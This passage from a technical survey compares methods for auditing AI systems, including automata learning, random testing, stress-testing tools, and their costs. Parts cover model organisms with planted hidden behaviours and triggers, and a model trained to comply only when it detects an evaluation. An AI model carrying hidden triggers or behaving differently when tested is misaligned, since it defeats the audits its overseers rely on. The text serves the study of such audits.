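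Planting a behaviour can also damage the target model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined Pando, a set of small models that follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their scores were 86% of the original model's for chat quality and 47% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them with another method repaired much of the damage. In another collection, two models each showed the planted behaviour in about 71% of cases, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. An auditor might notice such damage instead of the behaviour, or fail because the target can no longer explain its decisions.

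Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured general chat quality. They also recommend testing each target with the trigger removed, since a target that misbehaves everywhere is much easier to audit than the researchers intended.

The test set also needs clean targets. Without them, an auditor that always reports a hidden behaviour would never raise a false alarm. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the prompt tells the auditor that the target may have one planted behaviour or none, but also tells it to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak. Measuring how many false accusations this instruction causes requires clean targets.

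A written policy can supply the right answer for any episode it covers. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes an audit of small neural networks with planted flaws. Checking the networks' decisions against the written clinical protocol separated every flawed network from every healthy one. A language model given only test requests and scores, up to 150 per network, detected five flaws of other kinds but only one of three hidden triggers. It found that trigger because many of the requests fell close to it. Uniform requests alone would not have met the study's criterion. But a policy doesn't cover harms that its writers didn't think to forbid, and people may disagree about how to apply its vaguer rules.

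Exhaustive enumeration gives a complete answer for the refund bot, but for a real chatbot it covers only the chosen symbols and lengths, not every wording. Human labels can handle vague cases that code can't check, but they cover only the replies collected, so a flaw that no tester triggered gets no label.

### How the family of targets can decide the winner

Targets that are finite state machines favour automata learning. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) introduces L# and proves that L# learns a machine with n states exactly, using at most n − 1 equivalence queries. This guarantee requires correct answers to those queries and a target with finitely many states.

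When Pellen and colleagues compared their learning-based method with random testing, their method found every violation in every repetition, while the random tester found only about 70% of them. But all 77 targets in the study were deterministic Mealy machines that earlier researchers had obtained through automata learning. The collection therefore excluded systems that couldn't be learned this way, and the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on them.

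*Automata from Agent Traces* concludes that language-model agents can be described by compact structural abstractions, although they seem complex. If so, a collection of finite machines might represent them fairly. But the size of these machines depends only on the chosen list of activities, so a small machine may miss the behaviour an auditor cares about.

Shallow, frequent faults favour random testing. Suppose the refund bot gave in after a single claim. Then 99 of the 243 five-message episodes, or 41%, would contain a wrongful approval, and a random tester would need about 2.5 episodes on average to find one. L* needs nine episodes for its first table, so it can hardly improve on this. If most targets have such faults, random testing will look as good at finding them as any elaborate method.

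Both methods fail on a combination lock, a machine that opens only after a secret sequence of n inputs, each chosen from k possibilities. Any wrong input resets it, and its replies are the same until it opens. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) credit the example to Edward Moore.

A lock with 30 possible inputs and a four-input combination has only five states, but there are 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences to try. Every failed attempt gets the same reply, so each one rules out little more than itself. As with the refund bot, L* starts with a one-state hypothesis and keeps it until the equivalence test happens to hit the combination. A random tester also has to find the combination by chance. Given the combination, L# could learn the rest of the lock in roughly 750 queries, based on the main term of its query bound, k·n².

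The refund bot misbehaves after a particular sequence of three inputs, and each input has only three options, so an auditor has just 27 sequences to try. A language model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase can be much harder to catch. Researchers should include a few such models to show where every auditor fails, but if the test set contained nothing else, every auditor would score zero and the results couldn't rank them.

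### When adaptive queries provably help

A lock is hard because failed attempts reveal nothing about what to try next. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove how much informative failures can help. They study image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a small pattern that makes the classifier return one particular label. The auditor has to name a pattern that triggers that label. It knows a list of H possible classifiers and how each would respond to every pattern, but not which one it is facing.

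Hwang and Seok built two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Each pattern triggers the same-numbered classifier in both families, and any given label is returned for that pattern by as many classifiers in FAST as in SLOW. The families differ only in which classifiers return which of the other labels. In FAST, a failed attempt can still reveal one binary digit of the classifier's number, so each reply can halve the remaining possibilities, whereas a reply in SLOW may rule out only one.

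When H is at least 12, the best possible auditor therefore needs, in the worst case, log₂(2H/3) queries for FAST and H/3 − 1 for SLOW. If the auditor learns only whether an attempt succeeded, both families become locks and require H − 1 queries. Hwang and Seok trained real classifiers for three values of H. All 6,048 replies they checked matched the design, so the predicted query counts applied exactly.

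| Possible classifiers | FAST, all labels visible | SLOW, all labels visible | Either family, success or failure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The difference remains even if some failures are acceptable. With 48 possible classifiers and success-or-failure replies, an auditor allowed to fail half the time still needs 23 queries.

So adaptive querying helps when replies to failed attempts narrow down the remaining possibilities. If the refund bot answered a second claim with "let me check that", an auditor could see that the bot's state had changed before asking for a refund. An auditor that reduces every reply to pass or fail loses this information. The proof covers image classifiers from a known list, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot. But it shows that two test sets with the same flaws, at the same frequency, can give adaptive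 auditors very different advantages over random testers.

### Measuring what existing tests miss

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure the gaps in existing tests for agents that use tools such as email or payments. Their program, SafeAudit, has a language model list realistic sequences of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. The model then turns these patterns into concrete requests from different kinds of user. In one case, a user asks the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different one.

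SafeAudit checks whether an existing benchmark already covers a generated case by turning the benchmark's cases into short safety rules. It adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and drops the generated case as soon as a judge rates the agent's behaviour safe. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases that remain unsafe after every rule.

The SafeAudit paper compared its method with two simpler generators, giving each a budget of 500 cases. One asked a language model directly for unsafe patterns, and the other worked from a list of risk categories. Across three benchmarks, each with four environments and three agents, SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons. Its rate averaged 31% and ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. The paper's headline figure is more than 20%, but every rate on the AgentHarm benchmark was below 20%.

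Nobody can count all unsafe behaviour, so the uncovered rate can't measure the share of it that a benchmark misses. The rate also varies by agent. In five environments from one benchmark, it was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 but 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B, probably in part because some agents apply the rules to new cases better than others. Changing the judge also changed SafeAudit's lead over the direct generator in the email environment, from 25 percentage points to 12, although SafeAudit stayed ahead under both judges in all four environments tested.

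As the researchers raised the number of cases from 10 to 100, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. It could have levelled off because the generator stopped producing new kinds of cases, so this doesn't show that the tests had covered nearly all the possible failures. The study is better evidence that existing benchmarks have gaps than of how large those gaps are. For comparing auditors, the results suggest adding episodes that none of the competitors wrote, using a generator that works through the possible sequences of tool calls.

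### From tested episodes to a bounded claim

A perfect score doesn't guarantee anything about untested episodes. Vaandrager and Melse point out that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave correctly for N inputs and differently afterwards. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) extends the problem to targets that can recognise a test. He trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. An audit that always includes the signal can't distinguish this model from one that always complies.

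An auditor can still make a bounded claim by stating which distribution the episodes come from. If 300 independent episodes from that distribution contain no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such episodes would contain one. The same reasoning gives the sample-size formula for equivalence queries. The claim holds only if the target behaves the same way in use as in the audit, so it fails for a target that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

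An auditor can also declare an assumption about the target's structure. Vaandrager and Melse assume that a tester can reach every state by one of a listed set of sequences followed by at most k further inputs. For the refund bot, the list could contain the empty sequence and M, with k equal to 1. They prove that two established ways of generating tests expose every fault in any machine that fits such an assumption. The claim does not cover a secret combination that lies deeper than the declared k, but anyone who suspects one can ask for a larger k, which requires more tests.

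## Counting cost and matching budgets

A mediocre method can beat a better one if it has a larger budget, because the budget allows more tests, which support a stronger claim. Two auditors who send the same number of queries can still spend very different amounts, because audits have many expenses besides queries.

### What an audit spends

Most providers charge for a language model by the token, a word or piece of a word. They have one price for the text the model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. If the auditor or the judge is a language model, it adds charges of its own. People also spend time setting up the audit and checking its reports. The total cost is

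C = S + E(t + a + j) + Rh

where S is the cost of set-up and E is the number of episodes. The average costs per episode are t for the target, a for the auditor (including any computing it does) and j for the judge. R is the number of reports that people check, and h is the cost of checking one.

The cost of running the target grows faster than the length of the conversation, because chat software typically resends the whole conversation with every new message. If each message has 50 tokens and each reply has 150, the target processes 100q² − 50q input tokens in an episode of q queries. That is 2,250 tokens for five queries and 39,000 for twenty, about 17 times as many. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the difference in cost.

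Suppose two auditors each send 1,000 queries to a shop's chatbot. The first is a random tester that sends prepared phrases in 200 episodes of five queries. The second is a language model that writes its own messages in 50 episodes of twenty queries. It rereads the conversation and 500 tokens of instructions before each message. A judge reads every finished episode and writes a 100-token verdict. All the models cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and human labour costs $60 an hour. These prices, like the labour figures in the table, are invented.

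| Item | Random tester | Auditor model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $2.40 | $5.40 |
| Auditor | $0 | $5.30 |
| Judge | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| **All model charges** | **$3.00** | **$11.15** |
| Set-up (3 hours; half an hour) | $180 | $30 |
| Checking reports at $4 each (10; 25) | $40 | $100 |
| **Total** | **$223** | **$141.15** |

The auditor model costs almost four times as much as the random tester in model charges, but the random tester costs more overall because someone had to choose its symbols and write its phrases. The company wouldn't have to repeat the set-up in a second audit of the same bot, so if everything else stayed the same, the random tester would cost $43 and the auditor model $111.15.

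Checking reports can easily become the largest item in an audit's budget. In Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models, GPT-6 Astra produced 1,089 reports and the script produced 45. At four minutes per report, a person would have needed 73 hours to check Astra's reports and three hours to check the script's.

The cost of an audit also depends on which models it uses. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) lists the prices of 28 models in September 2026. A million input tokens cost $0.10 for the cheapest models and $10 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Replacing a cheap judge with one of these two could increase spending on the judge a hundredfold without sending the target more queries.

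Researchers can estimate the cost of a fixed test suite before they run it. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes audits of whether language models had really improved through self-training. Each method required 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems from four saved versions of a model, or about 600,000 answers. The three main audits cost $1,465. The number of answers and their average length determine nearly all of the budget. The cost of an adaptive audit is harder to predict because each query depends on the last reply, but the auditor can still set a cap.

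Several of the study's control analyses required no new queries, because the researchers could run them on answers they had already collected. Some baselines can also reuse existing data. For example, a company that has stored the transcripts of its random tests can train a passive learner on them without sending more queries.

### Equal queries, equal money or equal accuracy

Matching the number of target queries is the simplest way to compare methods, because queries are easy to count and every black-box method has to send them. It is also the right choice when access to the target is the scarce resource, for example because the provider limits how many messages an account can send. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple methods of testing models' safeguards stayed competitive once every method had the same number of target queries, and that the ranking of methods changed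 with that number.

But audits that use the same number of queries can still differ greatly in the other resources they use. Counting only target queries leaves out the extra text that the auditor model in the table reads and writes. Queries can also differ greatly in content. Each request in Fang and colleagues' audits normally contains ten factual questions, while each request in a similar method from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to pick one item from a short list.

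Matching budgets by money covers everything that has a price. The auditor model's $11.15 in model charges would pay for about 740 episodes of the random tester instead of 200. If the random tester still found less, the auditor model would have justified its cost. But prices change. In Fang and colleagues' records, the output price of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rose from $1.20 per million tokens in March 2026 to $3.50 in September. A paper should therefore also report token counts and hours of work, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

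The third approach, which suits an auditor who has to meet a standard, is to fix the accuracy and report the budget each method needed to reach it. For example, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the auditor first decides what rates of false alarms and misses are acceptable, then calculates how many queries the audit needs. The paper counts queries instead of tokens because separate replies are independent, while the symbols within one reply depend on each other. A longer reply costs more money but can't replace another query as evidence.

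The result of an equal-accuracy comparison depends heavily on the accuracy required. Every method may reach a low threshold almost immediately, while some may never reach a high one and so have no cost to report.

### Why a curve is better than one point

A curve of F1 against budget shows how well each method predicts violations as the budget grows. Readers can look up the F1 for their own budget, or the budget needed to reach a given F1.

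The refund bot shows how two curves can cross. Suppose a random tester runs five-message episodes and predicts no violations until it finds one. Someone then writes the rule that the bot approves a request after any two earlier claims, and this rule has an F1 of 0.79 on the full set of five-message episodes. L* uses nine episodes to fill its first table, then runs random five-message episodes until one contradicts its first hypothesis. Suppose it always needs 18 more episodes to complete the enlarged table, as it did after M, M, R. Its machine is then correct and has an F1 of 1.

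Each random episode has a 33 in 243 chance of containing a violation. After n episodes, the random tester's average F1 is therefore 0.79 × (1 − (210/243)ⁿ). L* needs 27 episodes for its tables, so from the 27th episode on, its average F1 is 1 − (210/243)ⁿ⁻²⁷.

| Episodes | Average F1, random tester | Average F1, L* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
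| 60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

L* overtakes the random tester at the 38th episode. Comparing the two methods at 20 episodes would make L* look useless, while comparing them at 60 would make it look clearly better. These results are averages over many repetitions. In any single run, L* jumps straight from 0 to 1, so a comparison based on one run at 35 episodes would depend mostly on luck.

L* also can't confirm that its machine is correct. It builds the right machine after about 34 episodes on average, but with the earlier settings it then runs 88 more to test it. If a comparison counts every episode a method runs before it stops, L* uses about 122.

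Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, give a general reason why such curves cross. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input reveals an error or none does. An ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group. A random tester ignores the groups, but each of its tests takes less time because it needs no analysis. They measure progress by the share of all inputs that belong to a group already tried. The systematic tester progresses at a steady rate on average, while the random tester starts fast and slows down as more of its tests fall into groups it has already tried.

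To cover a share x of the inputs, the systematic tester can be worth using only if each of its tests costs less than

1 / (2.718 · x(1 − x))

times as much as a random test. For 90% of the inputs, the limit is about 4.1. It falls to 1.5 for 50% and rises to 37 for 99%, so an expensive method makes more sense when the audit has to be thorough. The formula gives the highest limit that any mixture of group sizes allows. If there are many groups of equal size, the limit for 90% is only about 2.6.

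In practice, testers don't know the groups in advance, so a systematic method has to use even fewer resources. The theory also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which is often untrue of language models.

Choosing queries well can save more of them when informative queries are rarer. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) concerns audits that check whether a model saw a particular text during training. Only some positions in the text carry any evidence. If their share is ρ, an auditor who picks positions at random needs about 1/ρ times as many as one who picks only informative positions, or 20 times as many when ρ is 5%. But this calculation compares random choice with an oracle that already knows where the evidence is, and a real method has to use some resources to find it.

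### BAFA: fewer queries but more computing

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA, their method for measuring performance gaps between social groups, with simpler methods by counting the queries each needed to reach a fixed accuracy. BAFA first queries a small balanced sample. It then trains two small stand-in models that both fit the replies so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. Next, it queries the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most. Its estimate is the midpoint between their two gaps.

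They tested BAFA on a hate-speech detector with a large planted gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to recognise professors from short biographies. They ran every method from 20 random starting points. The table gives the number of queries each method had used when its average error first fell below 0.02, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Hate-speech detector | Biographies |
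|---|---|---|
| BAFA, choosing by disagreement | 144 [98–190] | 340 [248–432] |
| BAFA's estimate, stratified samples | 457 [320–594] | 512 [380–644] |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 [1,268–7,652] | 1,748 [564–3,060] |
| Power sampling | 8,436 [7,876–8,836] | 5,396 [516–5,988] |

Power sampling favours texts on which the target's score is close to 50%. The paper's main result is that BAFA needs up to 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. This ratio is very uncertain because the interval for stratified sampling on the hate-speech detector is very wide. At the interval ends most favourable to stratified sampling, the ratio would be about seven, which is still a large reduction.

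Most of BAFA's saving comes from making better use of the replies, which an auditor could also do with queries chosen in a simple way. The method in the second row calculates the estimate as BAFA does but chooses its queries by stratified sampling. On the hate-speech detector, the calculation alone reduces the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries actively reduces it by a further factor of about three. On the biographies, the factors are 3.4 and 1.5.

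The same experiment looks less dramatic when both methods use the same number of queries. After 1,000 queries to the hate-speech detector, BAFA's average error was 0.010 and stratified sampling's was 0.039. Cutting the error to about a quarter is a good result, but it sounds less impressive than using 41 times fewer queries. Errors tend to fall slowly once they are small, so a modest difference in accuracy can correspond to a very large difference in queries.

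On the biographies, BAFA's average error after 100 queries was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. After 250 queries, BAFA had the lower error, at 0.022 compared with 0.043. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that BAFA's early errors come from the mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the much smaller stand-in models.

On the biographies, BAFA needed 148 queries to bring its average error below 0.05, and stratified sampling needed 212. But the true gap in this experiment was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who answered "no gap" without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05. The comparison at an average error of 0.02 is therefore much more informative.

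BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing. Training the stand-in models and choosing the queries took an average of 17 to 40 seconds per query on a graphics processor. For the biographies, 340 queries at about 17 seconds each take 1.6 hours. If a processor costs $1 an hour, the auditor spends about $1.60 on computing to avoid 1,408 queries to GPT-4.1-mini. BAFA therefore saves money only if a query costs more than about 0.12 cents. At the September 2026 prices in Fang and colleagues' list, that amount would buy about 1,000 tokens of input and 450 of output, and a short biography with a list of scores may well cost less. BAFA can still be the better choice when the provider restricts queries or when privacy rules limit how much personal data the auditor may send. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the computing conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources.

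### STELLAR: a budget in hours

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same amount of time. STELLAR describes each test message by features such as its topic, politeness and spelling mistakes, and a language model turns the chosen features into a message. It starts with random combinations of features, keeps the ones that came closest to causing a failure, mixes and changes their features, and tests the results.

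The study compared STELLAR with three baselines: random combinations of the same features; ASTRAL, an earlier tool designed to cover as many combinations as possible; and a combinatorial tester designed to cover the combinations of every four features. Each method had two hours to find unsafe replies from six language models. In a second test, without ASTRAL, each had three hours to find faults in navigation assistants for cars. The researchers averaged the results over six runs.

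STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the other methods, and 2.5 times as many on average. The comparison with random search is the most useful, because STELLAR and random search used the same features. ASTRAL used its own smaller set of features, so its results reflect the features as well as the search. ASTRAL beat random search and the combinatorial tester on only two of the six models.

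A time limit includes each method's own computing time, which a query limit leaves out. But the number of tests then depends on how quickly the models reply, so Sorokin and colleagues also report failures as a share of tests. In the safety study, STELLAR's share was on average 2.2 times that of the best other method, so its lead didn't come only from running more tests.

STELLAR's lead over random search mostly disappears when the measure is the variety of failures found. The researchers grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. In the safety study, random search reached more groups than STELLAR on four of the six models and tied on one. On DeepSeek-V3, for example, random search reached 89% of the groups and STELLAR 79%. STELLAR did slightly better on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break, with 98% against 96%. On the navigation assistants, STELLAR matched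 or beat random search every time. STELLAR is the better choice for a company that wants many examples of failure from a two-hour test, but random search might do as well for one that wants a list of different problems.

The judge adds some uncertainty. In the safety study, GPT-4o-mini gave the scores that guided STELLAR's search and decided which replies were failures, with different instructions for each task. Its F1 on labelled examples was 0.79. Unlike random search, a search guided by a judge can drift towards replies that the judge gets wrong, as happened with one of the trained auditors in PROBE.

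### Fixed and repeated costs

Some methods, such as KBF, are expensive the first time and cheap afterwards. KBF checks whether a reseller of access to language models really provides the model it advertises, since a dishonest reseller could save money by substituting a cheaper one. In the first step, called enrolment, the auditor collects obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if some answers are wrong. The auditor then sends the reseller the same questions and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones. The auditor flags the reseller only if the count is higher than the genuine model's own inconsistency can explain.

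In May 2026, Fang and colleagues enrolled six models for $7.07 in total, or between $0.31 and $2.17 each. Excluding enrolment, an audit costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested, and $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives no enrolment cost for GPT-6 Astra, but enrolling Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.06. With enrolment included, the first audit of a reseller of Claude Opus 4.6 therefore costs about $2.30, and the costs average about $0.45 each over ten audits.

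Miao and colleagues' method has the same cost structure. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, and compares how often each answer comes up. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model, but these figures exclude the cost of first recording the genuine model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the recording took 5,000 requests at the same price. It would cost as much as 20 audits, so an auditor who ran only one audit would spend 21 times the quoted amount.

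A fixed cost recurs when the reference model changes. Fang and colleagues retested their stored answers against the genuine models. All 16 sets still worked after seven weeks, but two models no longer matched their stored answers after nine. In a later check of 11 models, about six months after enrolment, GLM-5's new answers contradicted 16.5% of its stored ones, up from 4.2%. If an auditor enrols Claude Opus 4.6 again every seven weeks and audits one reseller a week, enrolment adds about $0.29 to the $0.24 cost of each audit.

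The same reasoning applies to automata learning. Suppose it takes 2,000 queries to learn an automaton that models a shop's chatbot, while a random tester uses 300 queries per audit. The random tester will have used 1,800 queries after six audits and 2,100 after seven. Learning the automaton therefore takes fewer queries in total by the seventh audit, if the chatbot hasn't changed and consulting the automaton requires no further queries.

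The provider may update the model without notice, so the auditor can't assume that the target hasn't changed. If the auditor uses 100 queries before each audit to check the machine against the bot, the two methods will have used the same number of queries after ten audits, and the machine will have used fewer after the eleventh.

If the bot changes often, the machine may never save queries. With a 20% chance of a change between one audit and the next, a machine lasts for five audits on average and takes 400 queries per audit before any checks, more than the random tester's 300. With a 10% chance, it lasts for ten audits on average and takes 200 queries per audit. The checks would raise this to 300, the same as random testing.

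There is also less reason to repeat an audit if the target is the same. The learned machine is most useful when the company has a new question about an old bot, such as whether a customer whose request was refused can still get the refund later in the conversation. The company can answer this from the refund bot's three-state machine without new queries, because in that machine the episode M, R, M, R ends in an approval. The random tester may not have to start again either, because its stored transcripts might already include such an episode. A fair break-even calculation should therefore count, for the random tester, only the queries that its old transcripts can't replace.

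## How automata learning has fared against simpler testers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare an automata-learning auditor with simpler testers on a language model and report both F1 and cost. Several studies come close. Lin and colleagues tested real conversational agents with AgentEval, but it builds a workflow graph once and isn't an active learner like L*. In PROBE, Mishra and colleagues gave every auditor the same target, scenarios and number of turns, but none built a state machine. Bhattamishra and colleagues learned state machines from language models, but they compared their learner with L*, not with a random or plainly prompted tester.

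Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because a conversational agent doesn't answer membership and equivalence queries. But an auditor can still get noisy answers to membership queries by running episodes.

The closest evidence comes from studies that used a different target, learner or competing method. How far their results apply to a chatbot depends on what the simpler tester was, what the test set contained, what resources each method had and how many targets the researchers tried.

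### Language models against L* and TTT

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, tested language models as learners instead of as the usual targets. They compared the models with classic learners at identifying hidden automata, each of which accepts or rejects any string of a's and b's. A program that knew the automaton answered membership and equivalence queries, so the learners had a perfect equivalence oracle, which no auditor of a chatbot has.

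The test set contained 80 random automata, 20 in each of four size groups, from 2–3 states to 8–9 states. The classic learners were L* and TTT, a 2014 successor that needs fewer queries when counterexamples are long. For each automaton, a language model could make up to twice as many queries as L* or TTT had needed, whichever was fewer.

L* and TTT identified all 80 automata. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six language models, identified 85% of those with 4–5 states. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some of its steps, identified 15%, and three models that ran without reasoning identified no automaton with four or more states. In the largest group, no model identified more than 25%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded there, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. Menaged and colleagues conclude that the agents are far less robust and efficient than the classic algorithms.

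L* and TTT were guaranteed a perfect score, because both provably succeed with such an oracle and the budget was based on their own query counts. The 45.8% is a rough figure because it averages at most five successful runs, given a 25% success rate on 20 automata. It also leaves out the failures, and the budget stopped any run that would have needed more than twice as many queries.

The oracle also affects which learner looks efficient. In one example, the hidden automaton accepts every string that contains a b, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it using only three equivalence queries. An auditor without an oracle would have to replace each query with a round of random tests. With the earlier settings, the three rounds take up to 74, 88 and 102 strings. The last column below gives the fewest strings each learner would need, assuming that every wrong machine fails on the first string tried.

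| Learner | Membership queries | Equivalence queries | Total with the oracle | Fewest strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 3 | 3 | 104 |
| L* | 5 | 1 | 6 | 79 |
| TTT | 7 | 2 | 9 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 2 | 9 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from the learner that needs the fewest queries to the one that needs the most. It relied on equivalence queries in most of the experiment. In 92.5% of its runs, it made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which the classic learners never do. Its disadvantage would probably be larger in a real audit than in the published counts.

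The language models were also expensive to run, while L* and TTT are ordinary programs that cost almost nothing. The 480 language model runs cost about $1,200, an average of $2.50 each, and the largest took about 20 hours and cost about $50. On these targets, the automata learner was both better and cheaper, mainly because the targets already used two symbols, so nobody had to design an abstraction.

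Menaged and colleagues also looked at why the models failed. They gave three passive learners the answers that each unsuccessful model had collected. If any of the learners could work out the automaton, the model had gathered enough information but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This accounted for a larger share of failures among the stronger models, while the weaker ones mostly hadn't gathered enough information. An auditor could therefore let a strong language model choose the messages and have a passive learner construct the state machine.

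The models also wasted more queries as a run went on, either by repeating a query or by proposing a machine that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wasted about one query in five. Repeating a message to a chatbot can be useful, because the reply may change, but proposing a machine that contradicts earlier answers is a mistake with any target.

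The perfect scores of L* and TTT don't carry over to a chatbot, which replies variably to free text and may not be a small finite machine. The language models' trouble keeping track of evidence is more likely to carry over, at least for models that have to do it without running code. In this experiment, the models could only make the two kinds of query, and they saw their earlier queries and answers but not their earlier reasoning.

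### Newer agents in the Model Auditor game

Agents that can write programs have done much better on a related task. In Model Auditor, a game in *Learn2Play Bench*, an agent has 40 probes to investigate an unfamiliar state machine. It must then predict the machine's outputs over ten steps it hasn't seen, with no feedback until the test ends. Each of the five attempts uses a new machine, so the agent can reuse its method of investigating but not its answers.

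The machines combine four mechanisms. One compares inputs with a threshold, one adds them and keeps the remainder after division by three, one stores a level that moves up and down, and one delays its input by a step. The developers tested 31 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Twelve reached the top score of 100 at least once in each of three trials. The highest score among students who played the game was 70.

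The average over all five attempts separates the agents better than their best attempt does.

| Model | Software | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No memory between attempts | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 81.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 28.2 |
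| Best student | None | 19.2 |

OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex let a model run commands and work with files. Successful agents wrote programs that inferred the machine's rules and checked the predictions. The most thorough approach was to find a machine that fitted every reply so far, then check that any other machine that fitted would give the same test outputs. This doesn't require identifying the real machine completely. The developers found evidence of this approach in at least one trial for nine of the 11 combinations they checked.

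An agent that writes such a program has built its own passive learner. It starts the run as a plainly prompted auditor and ends it doing something close to automata learning, which makes it hard to separate the simple baseline from the elaborate method.

The game's baselines included no classic learner, and L* would probably have done badly. Each input takes three values and one component combines two inputs, so there are at least nine possible input combinations at every step. L* would need at least 81 two-step episodes to fill its first table, over twice the budget. The agents could manage with 40 probes because they looked for a few kinds of mechanism, while L* assumes only that the number of states is finite.

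It would be wrong to combine the two experiments into one ranking and conclude that new agents have overtaken L*. Nearly every condition differs.

| | Hidden automata | Model Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 80 unstructured random automata | One series of five machines built from four mechanisms |
| Oracle for complete machines | Perfect | None |
| Budget | Up to twice the better classic learner's queries | 40 probes |
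| Tools | Queries only | Often a command line as well |
| Success | The exact automaton | Outputs over ten steps |
| Attempts | One per automaton | Five, with the best and the average reported |
| Opponents | L* and TTT | Other agents and students |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model tested in both, and it had different tools each time. A fair test of whether agents now match L* and TTT would have both algorithms and an agent with a command line learn the same machines, with and without the structure that the agent can exploit.

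The small number of machines also makes the game's scores uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's average of 62.3 had a standard deviation of 47.2 across its three trials. Three of the setups with Claude Opus 5 got the same best score of 31 and the same average of 15.6 in all nine of their trials. This looks more like a fixed guess or a technical fault than an attempt to learn, and a constant-answer baseline would have helped to tell which.

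The most useful result for chatbot audits is that the same model can perform very poorly or almost perfectly, depending on whether it can use software to analyse its observations. A study that compares automata learning with a prompted auditor should therefore give the auditor a command line, or its baseline will be weaker than one any company could run. The high scores are less likely to carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot's behaviour doesn't come from a short list of mechanisms.

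### Black-box checking against random testing

Neither of these experiments included a random tester, but Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) included one in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, an extended version of their study of protocols and controllers. When one of the learner's provisional models predicts that an input sequence will break a written rule, black-box checking runs that sequence on the target. If the target breaks the rule, the method has found a violation. Otherwise, the model was wrong, and the learner uses the result to correct it. The method tests whether the model matches the target only when the model breaks no rule.

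This would help little with the refund bot's original flaw, because the first hypothesis breaks no rule and testing still has to find M, M, R. It would help more if the shop also had a rule against approving a refund after two refusals in the same episode. Once L* has learned the three-state machine, the program can predict that M, R, R, M, R breaks this rule, and one more episode confirms it. Only three of the 243 five-message episodes break the rule, so a random tester would need 81 episodes on average to find one.

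The study covers 77 models, 47 from implementations of network protocols and 30 from industrial controllers. Together the models contain 310 rule violations, counting each rule once per model. Black-box checking found 304 of these in at least one of 50 repetitions, and an average of 278 per repetition.

As in the earlier version of the study, black-box checking needed on average about 3% of the queries needed to learn the complete model first. This average covers only the 118 violations in models that the learner could finish, and for one of them the figure was 53%.

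Black-box checking saves few queries when the target satisfies its rules. On the 43 fully learned models that satisfied at least one rule, it needed 92% as many queries as ordinary learning on average, and up to 117%, to finish. A company can therefore stop early if it wants an example of a flaw, but it needs nearly as many queries as ordinary learning if it wants assurance that none exists.

Pellen and colleagues chose 48 violations to compare black-box checking with random testing. For each violation, they allowed the random tester up to ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries.

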